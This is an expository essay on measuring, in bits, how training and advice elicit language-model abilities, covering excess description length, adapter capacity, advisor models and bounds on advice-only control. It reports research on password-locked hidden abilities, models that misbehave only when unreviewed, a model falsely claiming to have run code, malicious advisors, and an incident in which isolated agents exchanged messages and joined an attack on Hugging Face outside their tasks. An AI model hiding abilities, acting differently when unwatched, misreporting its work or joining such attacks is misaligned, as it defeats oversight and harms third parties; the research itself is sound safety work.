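If the current model gives answer i the probability pᵢ, sending it takes ℓᵢ = log₂(1/pᵢ) bits. Some of these bits describe details that even the finished model can't predict. The finished model's average loss on new questions, L, estimates how many such bits each answer contains. Subtracting them leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

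EDL is the part of Alice's message that the model has absorbed in a form it can use on new questions.

In an invented example, two models learn to answer four-option questions, where a blind guess takes 2 bits. One already has the ability and only has to learn what kind of answer to give. Its first five answers take 2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, and every later answer takes 0.1. The other model lacks the ability, and its first five answers take 2, 2, 2, 1.9 and 1.9 bits. Its answers average 1 bit each over 1,000 answers, and after further passes through the data it reaches the same final loss as the first model.

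| Model | Answers | Bits sent | Final test loss | EDL | EDL per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Has the ability | 1,000 | 102.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
| Lacks the ability | 5 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Lacks the ability | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 900 | 0.9 |

After 1,000 answers, the second model has absorbed 360 times as much information as the first to reach the same loss. After only five answers, the second model has the lower EDL, because it has learned almost nothing. A low EDL therefore indicates elicitation only if the model has also improved a lot. The trend in EDL per answer is more informative, since it falls with more data for the first model and rises for the second.

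EDL also depends on the training procedure. If the learning rate is too low, losses stay high throughout the first pass, which raises EDL even if later passes bring the model to the same final loss. The high EDL from a badly tuned run could therefore lead us to mistake elicitation for teaching.

### Toy models of learning

In the simplest toy model in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the answers are random. With four options, each training answer takes 2 bits to send, and encoding a new answer with the final model still takes 2 bits, so the excess description length (EDL) is zero. This is true even if the model has memorized every training answer. Li and colleagues needed 190,000 trained parameters to make a network memorize shuffled digit labels, but none of that memorization would count as learning under EDL.

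A second toy model explains how one example can have a large effect. The expected reply to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If the model assigns these equal probability, encoding the first reply takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits and shows which kind of reply is expected. The EDL is only 1.6 bits, but the reply to every later question of this kind takes 1.6 fewer bits to encode.

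The paper also claims that a single yes-or-no label can remove far more than one bit of doubt about which of many rules is correct, but this can happen only when the label is surprising. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts "yes". Seeing "yes" removes ten bits of doubt, but the learner had given it a probability of 1/1,024, so sending it also takes ten bits. If half the rules predict "yes", sending the label takes one bit and seeing it removes one bit of doubt. On average, a yes-or-no label can't remove more than one bit. The paper's formal statement assumes that only one rule fits the label and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels. Both assumptions can be true only if there are as many possible labels as rules.

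Abilities with many separate parts take longer to learn. Suppose a model has to learn K words worth Δ bits each, and each training example shows one word at random. After n examples, with u = n/K, the expected EDL is

KΔ [1 − (1 + u)e⁻ᵘ].

For 5,000 words of 10 bits each, this gives about 230 bits after 500 examples, or 0.5 bits per example. EDL per example peaks at about 3 bits after roughly 9,000 examples and then falls, because by then most examples repeat known words. Total EDL approaches 50,000 bits.

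EDL is a poor measure of how much a model has stored until the model has seen most of the material. In the same example, the model has seen about 476 different words after 500 examples, and these contain about 4,760 bits. EDL is still only 230 bits because the model would not have seen most of the words in a new sample.

A rule that applies to few inputs also has little effect on EDL, even if the rule is important. If it saves 10 bits on 1% of questions, it lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits.

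In the last toy model, a task requires the words "The answer is" before each answer. A model can learn this format from a few examples, and its loss then drops quickly even though it is no better at finding the answers. Scoring only the answer avoids this problem. The GSM8K gain from thirteen trained numbers may also come partly from learning the format.

### Elicitation and teaching in trained models

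*Bits That Count* tests these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The experiments use Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When a model already had the relevant ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information.

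The trends matched the theory. In elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew, while in teaching it rose at first. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, EDL dropped almost to zero, so it wasn't just measuring how much the models had trained.

These comparisons alone can't rule out that the teaching tasks were harder in some other way. A further experiment gives better evidence because it changed what the model already knew. Teaching a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with operators, turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task. The information threshold fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the trend in EDL reversed. The earlier training had supplied most of the capability information, so the later training had much less to add.

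The results also suggest how large an adapter has to be. In elicitation, adapters began to do significantly worse than full training when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter. In teaching, the threshold was more than 1 bit per parameter. If eliciting an ability takes 100 bits, an adapter would therefore need about 1,000 to 10,000 parameters to perform about as well as full training. This is close to the "1,000s to 10,000s" of parameters that recovered 95% of the performance gap in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. An adapter with 100 bits of storage may therefore not be able to hold 100 bits of useful information.

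Better prediction doesn't always mean better performance. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, the smaller Qwen2.5 models learned to predict reasoning traces without learning to solve the problems, so their EDL could be positive. The 32B model improved substantially with an adapter that had only 0.03% as many trained parameters.

Directly changing a model's activations has the same limit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) describes Unlock, a method that finds a direction associated with an ability in one model's activations and maps it into another model. Unlock improved mathematical reasoning and made answers longer, but it worked best when the receiving model already had the ability. Transfer from a small model to a large one usually helped more than the reverse. These results make sense if the direction mainly selects an ability the receiving model already has.

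### Abilities behind a password

In most experiments nobody knows beforehand which abilities a model has, so it is hard to tell whether training added an ability or brought out one the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

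For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that full answers are more informative and harder to memorize. A choice among four equally likely options gives at most 2 bits, so 300 examples give at most 600 bits. A single 300-token program would give 300 bits if each token carried only one bit.

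Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, including some behind different passwords, so the demonstrations seem to have selected something as general as "answer like the strong model". When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but didn't reach its own full ability. Simple reinforcement learning could recover most of the ability without good demonstrations, as long as the model's first attempts were good enough to build on.

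Hiding an ability by fine-tuning might make it unusually easy to recover. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the password in place and got broadly similar results.

A behavior can take few bits to specify and still be hard to find. Suppose a password of ten random lowercase letters unlocks an ability in a model. Anyone who knows the password can unlock the ability with a 47-bit message, but blind guessing could take more than 10¹⁴ trials, even though the model has the ability the whole time. To avoid that search, an auditor has to find another prompt that works or change the model.

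*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities without the password that unlocks them. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a more resistant kind based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activations behind chosen outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can use it.

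An advisor that only writes text can't fine-tune the executor. In the code-generation test, an advisor with the password could unlock the ability with a very short message. Without the password, it would have to do better than the prompting methods that failed. The failure of many prompts is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent. The test doesn't show how often abilities become this hard to reach in ordinary models, because its models were trained to hide them.

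Training only part of an adapter can reveal behaviors that models rarely show. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on obvious examples of a behavior while updating a random fraction of the available parameters. They then divide the resulting behavior score by the score from updating all the available parameters. A high ratio suggests that the model already had the tendency.

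The first test used five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested nobody would review the answers. Ten methods based on prefilled text and unusual personas couldn't distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behavior. Limited training distinguished all five. It also worked for a behavior that no one had planted, in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adapter's numbers gave a ratio of 0.64 for this behavior. The ratio was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large prompt search had triggered.

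These ratios measure a model's tendencies more than its abilities. Gemma3-27b-it learned to express distress using 5% of the adapter's numbers, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. It can presumably write Greek already, and three words of text would be enough to request it. A behavior that takes many trained numbers can therefore be specified in a few words. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

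### The price of stored knowledge

If a model lacks some knowledge, the missing bits have to be supplied. Using controlled datasets of facts such as the capital of the USA, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after each parameter is rounded to eight bits. Estimates of how much GPT-style models can memorize when there is nothing to generalize are somewhat higher, at around 3.6 bits per parameter.

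At 2 bits per parameter, the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B could store about 15 billion bits of facts. The thirteen-number adapter could store 26 bits, or 47 at the higher rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so the adapter could store two or three capitals. It has no room for arithmetic, English or methods for solving word problems. A rank-1 LoRA adapter with 2.5 million numbers could store about 5 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, enough for hundreds of thousands of capitals.

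These calculations assume that an adapter stores facts as efficiently as a whole model, which may not be true. Still, the rate agrees roughly with the teaching results in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, where adapters fell behind at more than 1 bit per number. Limited storage could plausibly explain that result, but not why adapters fell behind in elicitation at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per number, when they should have had plenty of room left. A small adapter may be unable to make the right change to the model, as with the Llama and Mistral models that TinyLoRA barely improved.

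A text message can give a model new facts without changing its weights, because the model can read them from its context. The message has to contain every fact, so ten thousand capitals at 13 bits each take about 130,000 bits. The model loses access to the facts when the message leaves its context, unless it has saved them somewhere.

### The superficial alignment dispute

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much post-training adds to a model. That year, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their evidence was LIMA, a pretrained model that learned to follow instructions well from only 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe how Lin and colleagues then got a pretrained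 model to follow instructions with no further training, using a prompt that explained the task and gave a few examples.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that this picture is at best an oversimplification. In experiments with Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models, performance followed a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. A handful of examples gave answers the right style, but scores on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts kept rising with more examples.

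Under a power law, performance keeps improving as examples are added. Suppose each doubling of the examples removes a tenth of the remaining errors. Reducing the error rate from 40% to 20% then takes about 6.6 doublings, or almost 100 times as many examples, and reducing it to 10% takes another factor of almost 100. Someone who looked only at the effect of the first few examples would see a quick change in style and could miss the slow improvement that follows.

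Chen and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025, that fine-tuning for reasoning isn't superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show when training changes only its output layer, and found that reasoning tasks such as GSM8K needed more than this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that knowledge can be present in a model without being readable by a single linear layer. A short prompt can bring out an ability that output-layer training misses, because the prompt affects the computation in every layer.

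They reply to the power-law result that whether a task is superficial depends on the target score, so the score must be set first. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits, with access to the model, scores at least δ. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without the model but have a small b and a high δ with it.

For example, a program of at most 5,000 bits can get Olmo3-32B to 70% on GSM8K, but no program found within that limit gets it to 78%. LIMA's success with 1,000 examples is therefore compatible with the steady gains from further training.

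But this definition makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set values for b and δ because they see no principled way to choose them. Even with fixed values, nobody can measure a task's complexity without the model, and a failed search for a short program wouldn't refute the claim. For a useful test, researchers would have to state the task, the target score and the bit limit in advance, and critics and supporters would have to agree on how hard to search.

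The best post-trained scores are a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis. SmolLM3 scored far higher on GSM8K after post-training than the pretrained version did with any program. The later training may have taught something new, or it may have brought out abilities that the shorter search missed. Measuring EDL as the number of examples grows would help tell which. If EDL per example fell from the start, the extra training would mostly be making existing abilities easier to use. If it rose first, the model would probably be learning something it had lacked.

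## Experiments in which one model advises another

Since 2023, researchers have trained small models to write advice for much larger ones. Some of the gains seem to come from pointing the larger model to something it can already do, and others from supplying facts it lacks.

### Keywords as advice

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe an early experiment in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*. They wanted ChatGPT's summaries of news articles to resemble the reference summaries in a dataset. They couldn't change ChatGPT's weights, so they trained a small T5 model to advise it. The T5 model read each article and wrote only a list of keywords the summary should mention. ChatGPT then received both the article and the list.

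T5 first learned from examples to predict which keywords would appear in the reference summary. It then generated other keyword lists during reinforcement learning. For each list, ChatGPT wrote four summaries, and T5's reward depended mainly on how much those summaries overlapped with the reference.

With 1,000 to 4,000 training articles, the keywords raised ChatGPT's overlap scores by one to two points. ChatGPT already had the article, so the keywords added no information about the events, only about what the reference summary would probably emphasize. That information takes few bits. If an article has 100 possible keywords, there are about 75 million ways to choose five, so specifying the choice takes about 26 bits.

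In a second experiment, the advisor labeled the intention behind the next reply in a conversation. After training on 80 conversations, it raised ChatGPT's combined score on the dialogue dataset MultiWOZ by up to 41.4%.

### Advisor Models

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, let the advisor write any text it liked and trained it without example hints. They call the method Advisor Models. The advisor is a small open model, usually Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the executor is a commercial model whose weights stay fixed. They used three designs:

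- **Two-step.** The advisor reads the task and writes advice. The executor reads both and answers.
- **Three-step.** The executor makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the executor revises its answer.
- **Multi-turn.** The advisor writes advice before the executor starts and again as the work proceeds. In the software experiments, it saw the latest actions and their results after every five steps.

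Training uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the adapter experiments. Here each attempt is a piece of advice, and its reward is the score the executor gets when it uses that advice. Training needs only the executor's output, so the executor can run on another company's servers.

With the executors used in training, the results were:

| Task | Executor | Alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
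|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software issues, resolved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Kalamang is a language with very few written sources, and chrF measures how closely a translation matches a reference, character by character. Asawa and colleagues then gave the same advisors to executors that had played no part in the training:

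| Task | New executor | Alone | With the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions, accuracy | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Software issues, average steps | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for this model, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 19.1 to 14.4 steps.

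The tax results come from only 25 test questions. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.8%, which is what five runs on 25 questions would produce. GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points is therefore fewer than five questions per run. Repeating the runs averages out the randomness in the answers, but it doesn't show how the advisor would do on other questions.

### Pointing and supplying

The trained advisor's software advice mostly tells the executor, Gemini, where to look. For one bug, the untrained advisor wrote a long plan with headings, guesses about the cause and sample code. After training, it told Gemini to look at how the program implements its "statistics" property and gave a one-line command to search the files for that word. The word was already in the bug report, and Gemini could have run the search without help. Naming the next action still worked, although asking Gemini in its prompt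 to work more efficiently had made no measurable difference.

The executor already had the complete filing instructions, so the tax advice, too, probably helped by directing it to the relevant parts. In this three-step design, the advisor could point out a rule that the first attempt had missed or misapplied. GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini, which makes sense if the advice located errors and the stronger executor was better at correcting them. But the advisor may instead have worked out some answers and passed them on. Comparing the results with the advisor's own accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

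The Kalamang advice seems to contain much of the answer. The three executors scored 33.1, 40.2 and 46.2 on their own, and 45.8, 45.1 and 47.8 with advice. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 13 points to less than three. If the advice had only brought out what each executor already knew, the stronger ones should have stayed further ahead. A common ceiling could also narrow the gap, although a human expert scored 51.6, higher than any executor.

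A small model can evidently learn some Kalamang translation from scores alone. When Asawa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly by reinforcement learning, its score rose from 31.2 to 42.4. When they left Qwen2.5-7B unchanged and trained a 3B model to advise it, the score rose to 39.0, a gain about 70% as large. In the advised system, some of the information needed for translation is in the advisor's weights, and the advisor has to send the relevant part for every sentence to be translated.

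In another set of tasks, the executor lacked information about the user. For instance, each named user preferred a certain length for book and film reviews, but the prompt never stated it. The executor could already write a review of ten words or a thousand, so it lacked only the preferred length. With trained advisors, GPT-5 earned 85% to 100% of the maximum reward on three such tasks, compared with 40% to 60% with static prompts.

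The review-length scores look less dramatic once one examines the reward, which was

1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length).

Under this formula, a one-word review scores at least 0.5 with every user, because the error can't exceed the preferred length. A static prompt that scored 0.5 on this task therefore contained almost no information about the users. An advisor that scores 0.94 achieves 88% of the possible improvement over 0.5.

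Advice from Qwen2.5-7B made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues conclude that advice helps only when the advisor can learn something that the model it advises doesn't already know.

### How the bits add up

A fixed prompt supplies the same b bits for every input, whereas an advisor can send a different b-bit message with each input and so choose a different behavior each time. Over N inputs, the advisor sends Nb bits in total. Even a short message of 20 bits per input adds up to 20,000 bits over 1,000 inputs.

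Many of those bits may be repeats. Asawa and colleagues extended the review task to 100 users, each with a preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words. Specifying one of these 991 lengths takes about 10 bits, so specifying all 100 users' preferences takes about 1,000 bits. The test had five requests per user, so stating the exact length in every request would take about 5,000 bits, of which about 4,000 would be repeats.

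A single prompt containing the whole list would be shorter, but it barely raised GPT-4o mini's score. The model scored 0.62 with no information about the users, 0.63 with everyone's preferences in its prompt, and 0.85 with the trained advisor. The prompt contained all the necessary bits, but GPT-4o mini apparently failed to find or apply the right entry. The advisor looked up the entry and sent only what the current request needed. How much a message can steer an executor therefore depends on both the number of bits it contains and how easily the executor can use them.

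The length of the messages also doesn't include the information needed to specify the advisor. To reproduce the advised system, someone would need the advisor's roughly seven billion weights, or at least the change that training made to them.

### The advisor's need for feedback

In an example from Asawa and colleagues, training an advisor on 200 tasks, with 20 passes through them and eight attempts at each task per pass, takes 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls to the executor. They estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained with cheaper executors and transferred the advisors afterward.

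Training can take many attempts to find a small amount of information. In the original review task, five preferred lengths at 10 bits each total 50 bits. Training took five passes through 450 prompts. If each group again had eight attempts, that makes 18,000 attempts, or 360 per bit.

People had already done part of this search when they wrote the starting prompt, which told the advisor to think carefully about length. Without that hint, the advisor scored 0.749 after five passes and needed up to 20 to reach the 0.941 it had scored after five with the hint.

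### Which advice changes what the executor does

An advisor model can waste its training learning to give advice that makes no difference. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an executor, the model being advised, that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number. Advice to look up the number prevents a failed booking, while more detailed advice about the search may be correct but changes nothing.

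Their method, also called AdviSD, adds a second kind of feedback to the rewards. A reviewing model reads unsuccessful runs and flags decisions where the advice should have been different. The method then estimates how much each flagged piece of advice affected the executor's response:

c = average over the response's tokens of [log P(token | with advice) − log P(token | without advice)].

The probabilities come from the advisor because the executor's are unavailable. With base-2 logarithms, c is the number of bits per token that the advice saves when the advisor encodes the executor's response. This quantity is an average log likelihood ratio, like the evidence term in the odds formula for prompts.

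To set a threshold, the program replaces the advice with advice from other tasks and recalculates c without showing the substitute to the executor. It learns from flagged advice only if the size of c exceeds 95% of these comparison values. It also keeps flagged cases in which the advisor gave no advice.

The test executors were Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were the results on 320 tasks from BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns:

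| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| A second copy of the executor's model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards alone | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B trained with AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Choosing the same number of flagged decisions at random gave 62.9% and 60.6%, so the selection rule contributed much of the gain.

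In one training run with Claude, the threshold was about 0.59 bits per token. Early in the run, 58% of the flagged advice exceeded it, but only 32% did in the second half. Most of the flagged advice in the second half therefore shifted the predicted response no more than some unrelated advice would have. The measurement covers only flagged advice from imperfect runs, and the predictions come from an 8B model, so they may not match Claude's behavior.

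The advisor also learned to give no advice more often, with the share of such turns rising from 23.8% to 43.5% over the same run. A "no advice" message takes about one bit when it is this common, and it avoids interfering with an executor that is already doing well.

### Moving an advisor to another executor

The advisors in both studies usually helped executors they had not trained with, even ones from other companies. This is possible because the advice is in ordinary language, and any capable model can follow an instruction like "search the files for this word".

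Advisors still lose some effectiveness when transferred to another model. The advisor that raised GPT-4o mini's review-length score to 0.94 raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.433 to only 0.836. On BFCL-v3, AdviSD advisors swapped between Gemini and Claude scored below advisors trained for the model they were advising.

One reason may be that executors have different weaknesses. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) compared two frozen executors on DeepDive, a set of search tasks. One benefited from advice about what to search for, and the other more from advice to stop and answer with the evidence it had.

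### Advisors in commercial use

Anthropic sells a version in which the advisor is usually the stronger model. *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, that does the whole task and consults the more expensive Opus when it reaches a hard decision. Opus reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but it can't call tools or write to the user. The announcement contrasts this with the common orchestrator design, in which a large model divides the work among smaller ones.

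On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as advisor. Haiku still had to do all the searching, so the advice must have helped it search or interpret what it found. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher with the advisor and cost 11.9% less per task. This comparison isolates the advisor's effect less well, because the advised runs also used a special system prompt and had Sonnet's thinking turned off. Both results were reported by Anthropic, which makes the models.

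The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens. At four characters per token and Kolmogorov's rate for literary text, that is roughly 1,400 to 3,900 bits, far more than the short phrases in earlier sections. Shorter advice may work just as well. *Advisor tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, reports that capping the advisor's thinking and text at 2,048 tokens reduced its output about sevenfold on a hard reasoning test with no detectable loss of quality. With 40 samples per setting, the test could have detected only a large loss.

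The documentation requires an advisor at least as capable as the executor. The experiments with Qwen advisors show that a weaker advisor can also help, but usually after training on the task. Without that training, the same small models helped little and sometimes did considerable harm.

### When executors ignore advice

An executor that decides when to consult an advisor may rarely do so. Asawa and colleagues offered frontier models the advisor as an optional tool and found that they seldom called it. Anthropic's documentation describes the same tendency, especially in coding, and includes suggested instructions for when the executor should ask. Under these instructions, the executor should also "give the advice serious weight" but adapt if a step fails or a primary source contradicts a claim. An advisor's influence therefore depends partly on how far the developer tells the executor to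 trust it.

Executors that receive advice often follow it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* reports that its executors followed most advice exactly or in part. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) found less effect in a system where specialist models review a long task and a single executor acts. The executor changed or replaced its planned next action in 3 of the 12 rounds where the reviewers' advice departed from the plan, compared with 30 of the 75 where they only confirmed it. Disagreement did not measurably increase how often the executor changed course, but 12 rounds are too few to rule out a moderate increase.

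A model can receive correct advice and still give a wrong answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), one model attempted a problem, a second model with access to a nearly complete solution wrote feedback, and the first tried again. Accuracy consistently leveled off below the target. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the first model failed to use the feedback, not because the feedback was faulty. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the data explained this failure.

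An executor's gain from feedback also depends on its ability. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often models repaired a flawed response. User feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more points, but it repaired only 36% of the cases it would otherwise have missed, compared with 63% for the large model. The feedback came from users' messages, so these results are only indirect evidence about advice from another model.

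### When executors follow bad advice

The experiments with untrained advisors showed that executors don't reliably reject bad advice. In the three-step tax experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote its own answer first, but its accuracy still fell by 12.8 points after it read the advisor's comments, so it must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Advice from a capable model can also lower an executor's score. In the AdviSD experiments, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.5% on a set of telecom support tasks on its own, but only 83.6% with advice from a second copy of itself.

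*Under the Influence* (2026) tested both helpful and malicious advisors. Helpful advice raised the average success rate to 91.1%, and malicious advice lowered performance significantly. The damage varied widely even within one model. Claude Opus 4.8's performance fell by 75% in web navigation but by only 10% in merging code. On average, the models rated maliciously advised actions negatively and helpfully advised actions positively, but this didn't fully protect them from malicious advice.

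*XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading suggestions from a user. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the agents tended to go along with the suggestion almost immediately. In successful runs, they either noticed the flaw at once or came to disagree as results from their tools accumulated. Some agents later treated the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis, which would make it harder for a reader of the record to see where the idea came from.

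In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, messages between agents changed their behavior outside a designed experiment. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in a security test isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that their discussion turned to an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already in the discussion, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. The agents had similar goals and exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so the incident doesn't show that one short message would have been enough to change their behavior.

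## Could an advice-only system control a capable executor?

In the experiments on advice, the advisors never edited a file or opened a website. The executors did all of that, and their results still changed with the advice. This suggests an argument about AI systems that only write messages:

1. A capable executor can already do many things, some of them with large effects.
2. A message of few bits is enough to select among these behaviors.
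3. An advisor can send those bits.
4. An advisor that takes no actions can therefore bring about large outcomes.

The first premise holds for current commercial models with access to tools. They fix bugs in existing software and find information on the web, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. The premise holds less well for small, older models such as DeepSeek-7B, which hardly improved at mathematics even with a LoRA adapter.

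The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from tasks with a single answer. Seven tokens were enough to make text-davinci-002 reason in steps, and a 4,358-bit program brought the base model Olmo3-32B close to its best score on GSM8K. The smallest adapters had little effect on Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The experiments with commercial executors on long tasks didn't test for the shortest effective message, so the minimum number of bits for those tasks is unknown.

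Sending a short message is easy, but the advisor must also know which message to send, and the executor must act on it. The conclusion depends on both conditions, and the third premise includes neither. Small advisors met both on some of the tasks they were trained for, while untrained advisors often made the results worse. The argument therefore holds for some executors and tasks, but most of the experiments did not measure "large outcomes".

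### What a message of b bits can do

Suppose the advisor must choose one of 2ᵇ permitted messages. Let P(E | m) be the probability of an outcome E when the executor receives message m. If someone drew the message at random instead, the probability of E would be the average over all the messages:

P₀ = [P(E | m₁) + P(E | m₂) + …] / 2ᵇ.

The sum in brackets equals 2ᵇ × P₀. None of its terms is negative, so no single term can exceed the whole sum. For the best message, m*, this gives

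P(E | m*) ≤ 2ᵇ × P₀.

The best b-bit message makes an outcome E at most 2ᵇ times as likely as a random permitted message does. An advisor that knows the whole situation before choosing its message still can't exceed this limit, because it holds in every situation and therefore also on average. The advisor reaches the limit only if no other permitted message could produce E.

An advisor with 10 bits can send one of 1,024 messages. If E starts at a probability of 2⁻⁵, or about 3%, the bound is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁵ = 32, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed one. As many as 32 of the messages could each make E certain. If E starts at 2⁻⁶⁰, even a perfectly informed advisor can raise it only to 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

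The starting probability must be the probability of E when the executor receives a random message, not when it receives none, because an executor that waits for a yes or no may have no chance of producing E until it gets an answer, and a single bit could then make E certain. The bit count must also include every other choice the advisor makes. If the advisor can send its message at any of 1,024 moments, and the executor responds differently depending on the moment, the timing adds ten bits.

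Shared context can make an unlikely outcome much easier to select. Suppose the executor has a file of 1,024 numbered plans, and one of them leads to the outcome that started with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. A random ten-bit number produces that outcome with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, and the right number makes it certain, because the file supplies the other 50 bits. Pretraining has a similar effect on any behavior with a common name, because the behavior already has some weight in the model's mixture. A developer's instructions or an earlier conversation can also supply context.

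An advisor that sends n messages of b bits each can choose among 2ⁿᵇ sequences, so six ten-bit messages provide 60 bits. If six random messages would produce E with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the bound no longer rules out the advisor making E certain. The same limit applies if the advisor sees the result of each message before writing the next, because each choice contributes a factor of at most 2ᵇ and the factors multiply.

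Anthropic's advisor typically sends about 1,400 to 3,900 bits at a time. At that length, the bound rules out almost nothing of practical interest, and how readily the executor follows the advice matters far more.

### How much the advisor has to observe

An advisor that doesn't know the situation can't pick the best message. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, study how much a controller gains by observing a system before acting on it. They measure the controller's effect by the reduction in the system's entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify its state. Their main theorem is

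entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable without observation + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the system's state X. Each bit of observation can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example works like a coin under a cup. The coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can only turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't change the odds. Looking provides one bit, which lets the controller ensure the coin always shows heads and so removes one bit of uncertainty. A controller that could replace the coin with a new one, heads up, wouldn't need to look.

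An advisor can give the instruction "Book the cheaper flight" without knowing which flight is cheaper, because the executor checks the prices itself. An executor that couldn't check would depend on the message for this information, and a b-bit message can carry at most b bits about the prices.

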